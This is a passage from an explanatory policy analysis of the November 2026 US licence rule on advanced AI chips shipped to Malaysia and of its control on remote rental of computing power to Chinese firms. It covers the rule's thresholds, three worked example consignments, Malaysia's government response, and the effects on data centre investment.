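Evidence from prices in China is easier to gather. Epoch AI notes that smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Better enforcement should make smuggling more expensive and raise this mark-up, whereas if seizures rose only because more people were smuggling, the mark-up should stay the same or fall. But American licensing decisions and Chinese import restrictions also affect these prices, and neither has been stable. The fee that smugglers charge for the Malaysian route would be more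 informative, but few people outside the trade are likely to know it.

To estimate how many of the chips bought by Malaysian data centres are missing, officials could ask manufacturers for the serial numbers of servers sold to Malaysian addresses since July 2025, then visit a random sample of the sites and check which servers are still there. Manufacturers could also trace servers that turn up in China, as Gigabyte did, and publish the year and country of the first sale. If few of the traced servers sold after July 2025 had gone to Malaysian buyers and many had gone to buyers in Thailand or Indonesia, smugglers would probably have changed their route.

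## What did the US licence requirement of November 2026 change?

Since 19 November 2026, companies have generally needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship advanced AI chips to Malaysia, unless the recipient is American-owned. The same US rule limits how much computing power a data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Malaysia's permit rule applies only when chips leave the country or pass through it, so it doesn't cover chips imported for use in Malaysia or the renting of computing power.

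The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect at once and BIS is collecting public comments afterwards, until 19 January 2027. It applies to roughly the same chips as Annex I of the Malaysian Directive. (Following an executive order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the text refers to "SI semiconductors".)

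### What US law required just before

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had introduced a worldwide licence requirement, which covered Malaysia. BIS never enforced that rule, and the new one formally repeals it. Before the new rule, a seller in California could in practice ship H200s to a Malaysian-owned data centre without applying for a US licence.

Chinese-owned buyers had needed a licence since 17 November 2023, wherever they were, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* gives Malaysia as an example of a country where this requirement applied, and warns exporters not to consider only the recipient's location.

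BIS concluded in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over the internet, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 for its own data centre in Johor could therefore rent one in someone else's.

### The licence for chips going to Malaysia

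The new requirement applies to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. It covers shipments from the United States, re-exports from third countries and transfers within each of the five countries. A Malaysian company now needs a US licence to sell a server to another company in Malaysia.

The main exclusion is for recipients headquartered in the United States or belonging to a company that is. The seller must report these shipments to BIS but needs no licence under this part of the rule. Amazon and Microsoft can therefore keep adding chips to their Malaysian data centres fairly easily, while a Malaysian-owned competitor has to apply.

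BIS chose the five countries because they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". It gives this reason for all five together in the rule's summary, which does not mention Malaysia's permit rule. BIS clearly did not see the permit rule as a reason to leave Malaysia out. But it also listed Singapore, which has prosecuted more people over AI servers than Malaysia has, so Malaysia's inclusion is weak evidence of what BIS thinks of the permit rule in particular.

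*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the US licence requirement as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, which includes the allegations about the cloud company Megaspeed.

BIS also warned that if governments "tolerate evasion" of the rule, it might restrict imports from their countries, impose new licence requirements, downgrade the countries' status under US export controls or blacklist the companies involved. The threat of import restrictions must have been unwelcome to Malaysia, which was already trying to hold its US tariff at 19 per cent.

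### What a permit on departing chips cannot stop

A company in Shenzhen can rent 2,000 H100s in Johor, train an AI model on them over the internet and download it weeks later. This requires no Malaysian permit because the chips stay in Johor.

A trained model is easy to move. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up about 810 gigabytes and fit on a single hard drive. The Malaysian Directive covers only hardware. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled some trained models, but according to Morrison Foerster, the November rule also removes that control. The US no longer has a specific control on trained models, so it tries to stop the training instead.

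Malaysia's regulations do not require data centres to disclose their end users, so the government may not know that Chinese companies are using computing power in Johor, or how much. This could be true even if MITI enforced the permit rule perfectly.

The rental business is probably much larger than any smuggling through the airport. The industry estimates that half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. If so, that is about 700 megawatts, enough to run half a million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. The true number of chips must be much lower, because data centres also run ordinary servers for websites, payments and video. But the servers that customs seized in June and October would have held only 816 chips in total, at eight per server.

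### How the US now controls remote use

BIS applied the control to the hardware rather than declaring that renting out a chip is an export. Anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The exclusion for American companies applies only to the five-country licence, so this control still covers an American-owned data centre in Johor that rents enough chips to a Chinese customer.

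A data centre might also buy chips for a Malaysian bank and later rent them to a company in Beijing. Under the rule, this change of use can itself require a licence, even if the data centre's current owner had nothing to do with the original sale. Without this provision, an operator could avoid the control by waiting until the chips arrived before looking for Chinese customers.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the limit is equivalent to:

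12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s

That is 95 servers of eight chips each, which together draw a little over one megawatt, including cooling. With Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, a data centre would reach the limit with 333 chips, or 42 servers.

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, 758 H100s would need about four years to repeat the training run of the largest Llama 3 model, but they are plenty for training smaller models, adapting an existing one or serving many users. BIS appears to have set the limit low enough to cover any serious attempt to train a leading model without affecting small customers.

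An operator cannot avoid the limit just by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the total includes "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work over a network as if they were one site. Two data centres with no such connection can presumably each stay below the limit.

It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers at one site. The introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 H100s, each is well below the limit, but their combined total is more than two and a half times the limit. The law firm advises the industry to comment on the threshold and on how BIS calculates the total.

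#### The exemption for shopping and social media

The licence requirement for remote use does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security.

This matters in Malaysia because many Chinese customers there run that kind of business. Industry sources told Mustaffa that the rule would hurt some data centres more than others, partly because Malaysia also hosts computing for social media and e-commerce.

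The exemption could be difficult to police. Chips used to recommend videos can also train a language model, and an operator that rents out whole servers often can't see what the customer is running on them. The operator can ask for a written promise, but it would need some way to monitor use to check that the customer is keeping it.

#### Existing services have until February

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Because this penalty mainly affects an operator's next purchase, it should be more effective against a company that plans to expand, or that has to replace its chips every few years, than against one that expects to close soon.

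BIS decides these applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies to shipping an H200 from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting permission to use a chip in Johor than to ship it from there to China.

Morrison Foerster also points out that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. An operator that had relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 statements would have a decent defence, but might still hesitate to submit an application describing what it had done over the past two years.

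### Three consignments

The permit and the licence apply to different parts of a chip's journey. The next table compares three invented shipments. None of the buyers is Chinese-owned or plans to rent chips to Chinese companies.

| Consignment | US licence before 19 November 2026 | US licence now | Malaysian permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 new servers from California to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor | No | Yes | No |
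| 30 new servers from California to an Indian company in Mumbai, changing planes at Kuala Lumpur | No | No | Yes, if MITI asks for one |
| 10 used servers from a data centre near Kuala Lumpur to a Thai company in Bangkok | No | Yes | Yes, if MITI asks for one |

The Johor data centre needs no Malaysian permit to import the servers because the rule does not cover imports. Until November, it could receive them without authorisation from either government. Now the seller has to apply to BIS for a licence, unless the data centre belongs to an American company. If each server holds eight H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, the 100 servers have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million. The data centre would therefore also need permission under the remote-use control if it later rented all 100 servers to Chinese customers.

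The new US rule does not affect the shipment that goes through the airport to Mumbai. US law treats it as an export to India, which is not one of the five countries, even though it changes planes in Malaysia. MITI still expects 30 days' notice and decides whether to require a permit.

If a trader in Kuala Lumpur buys the servers before looking for a customer in Mumbai, however, the first leg is an export to Malaysia and needs a US licence. A smuggler who tells the first country that Malaysia is the final destination now has to explain why there is no licence for Malaysia, which he did not have to do in October.

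The sale from a data centre to a buyer in Bangkok now needs approval from both the Malaysian and American governments, because Thailand is on the American list. The seller can now get the American licence first and attach it to the Malaysian permit application, as the Directive requires. If the buyer were in Mumbai, the seller would still have no licence to attach.

If the data centre instead sold the ten servers to another operator in Johor, it would need a US licence but no Malaysian permit, so the US now controls sales between two Malaysian companies more tightly than Malaysia does.

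Shipments already on their way on 19 November can finish under the old rules if they arrive by 21 December, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Morrison Foerster notes that this relief has conditions.

Malaysian customs officers can open a crate at the airport, which American officials have no power to do. But the US can cut off a company's supply of new chips, which is a bigger threat to most data centres than a Malaysian fine.

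### How Malaysia responded

On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said data centre operators should comply with it, AsiaOne reported. He also said Malaysia did not yet fully understand what the rule required. Malaysia was asking the US Embassy and American trade officials about the licence requirements and about services that data centres provide to third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026).

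Johari promised to inform all 117 approved data centre projects, some already operating and others under construction, once Washington had officially communicated the requirements. The full text of the rule had already been public for two days, so operators could have their lawyers review it without waiting for the ministry.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim, by contrast, accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on other investors. The five-country licence does almost the opposite, since it exempts American companies and applies to everyone else.

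On 24 November, the US blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, three of them listed under Malaysia. According to Mustaffa, MITI responded by having the Malaysian Investment Development Authority tell data centres not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. MITI said Malaysia would not let itself be used to get round export controls. This was a notable step for a country that has long said it recognises only United Nations sanctions. MITI did not have to call this enforcement of American law because it was giving guidance to operators, although it took the list of companies from the US.

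A week later, Johari told Parliament that Malaysia had asked the US for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. The licence requirement should make such requests easier to answer, since sellers now have to tell BIS who is buying.

The government has also been considering a data centre law, which could require operators to disclose who rents their chips. This would give Malaysia its own information about remote use. Chinese customers might dislike the requirement, as might operators that compete partly by being discreet about their customers.

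By 6 December, the government was treating the rule as an economic problem as well as a legal one. Anwar told Johari and the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, to ask chipmakers and manufacturers how the restrictions would affect them, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). Anwar called the situation "quite worrying" but under control for now, and said tens of thousands of workers could be affected. Malaysia was still negotiating with the US. Anwar had also discussed a joint approach with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and wanted ASEAN, the South-East Asian regional bloc, to take a common position. That may be hard, because the rule names only four of its members and the others could gain data centres that Malaysia loses.

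A third part of the rule directly affects the chipmakers Anwar is concerned about. If a chip's designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips, the rule leaves packaging companies fewer ways to overcome BIS's presumption that an advanced processor is a controlled data centre chip. Malaysia now seems to be one of those countries. Most Malaysian packaging work is on ordinary chips far below the limits, so the immediate effect is probably small. The change could matter more to the advanced chip design business that Malaysia wants to build.

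### Shares, loans and planned data centres

Investors reacted before the rule took effect. On 17 November, shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian engineering contractor, fell by as much as 19.35 per cent to RM2.71, according to a report by The Edge Malaysia cited in EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). That was the day's low, which can exaggerate the loss. Still, contractors like this have good reason to worry. They are paid to build data centres, so a cancelled project hurts them sooner than it hurts an operator with existing tenants.

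Lenders became cautious too. Bankers had already described about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres as stalled. SemiAnalysis reports that banks put related loans on hold and that it has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. It also says Nvidia told its partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. The $12.58 billion covers more than Malaysia, and delayed contracts may still go ahead once BIS starts issuing licences.

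Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Johor, told Mustaffa that money was still in the market but had "become more selective". He expected trouble for projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply.

A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project, now in Shanghai, was more pessimistic, saying that up to half of the future capacity companies had signed for in South-East Asia might never be built. But that number may overstate the damage, because some of the capacity may have been speculative. He said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, half of it for Chinese clients, because the possible profit was larger than the penalty for not using the power.

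Official figures suggest the same. Johari said on 4 November that the 117 data centres would need up to 23,500 megawatts, about 17 times the capacity Malaysia has now. Malaysia would probably not have built all of that anyway, since its grid was already struggling to meet demand.

Not all the investment depends on China either. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor across all industries, with about RM60 billion, while China and Singapore had about RM38 billion each. American cloud companies can get chips without a licence, so they might gain customers.

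### Arguments for and against the rule

The best argument for the rule is that it covers the use of chips that never leave Malaysia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that advanced models could help hostile governments design weapons, spy on computer networks or spread disinformation, and a model trained in Johor is just as useful for those purposes as one trained in Shenzhen. If the US is right to keep the strongest chips out of China, it makes little sense to let Chinese companies rent thousands of them in Malaysia. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as bringing the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments.

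John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), defended the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026): "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." The US had approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200s to China earlier in the year, so his statement holds only if the H200 is not among the "most advanced" chips. But the rule also covers rentals of the H100, an older and weaker chip. A Chinese company could have a licence to own H200s in China and still need another licence to rent enough H100s in Johor.

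The case for the five-country licence depends more on how much smuggling there is. SemiAnalysis says, based on its own data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be over a million H100s, above Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 but within its range. A licence application at least makes the buyer identify itself before it gets the chips, and gives investigators a document to compare with what they find later.

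But a smuggler can lie on a licence application as easily as on a customs form, or ship through a country that is not on the list of five. India and Vietnam are not on it, although investigators have traced earlier shipments of restricted chips to China through both. (A separate, older licence requirement may apply to some unlisted countries.) An honest Malaysian operator, meanwhile, has to wait for US approval even if all its customers are Malaysian.

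The exclusion for American companies makes this worse, at least from Malaysia's point of view, because it gives them a commercial advantage over Malaysian rivals. A Malaysian minister could reasonably suspect that this was partly why the US included it. The exclusion is also easy to defend on security grounds, since the US government can inspect and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one.

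Critics have also complained about how the US made the rule. According to BIS's own press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said in Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. BIS has the staff who know how chip controls work in practice, and it will have to decide the applications, though a rule isn't bad just because others wrote it. Malaysia was still asking basic questions about data centre services the day before the rule took effect, which suggests that more consultation would have helped.

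Chinese companies will probably adapt. SemiAnalysis expects their AI labs to train models in China and run the finished ones abroad. The limit of 12,000,000 applies to both kinds of work, but running a model is much easier to divide between small, unconnected sites that could each stay below the limit. Malaysia might then keep a fair amount of its Chinese business, spread across smaller sites that are harder for either government to track.
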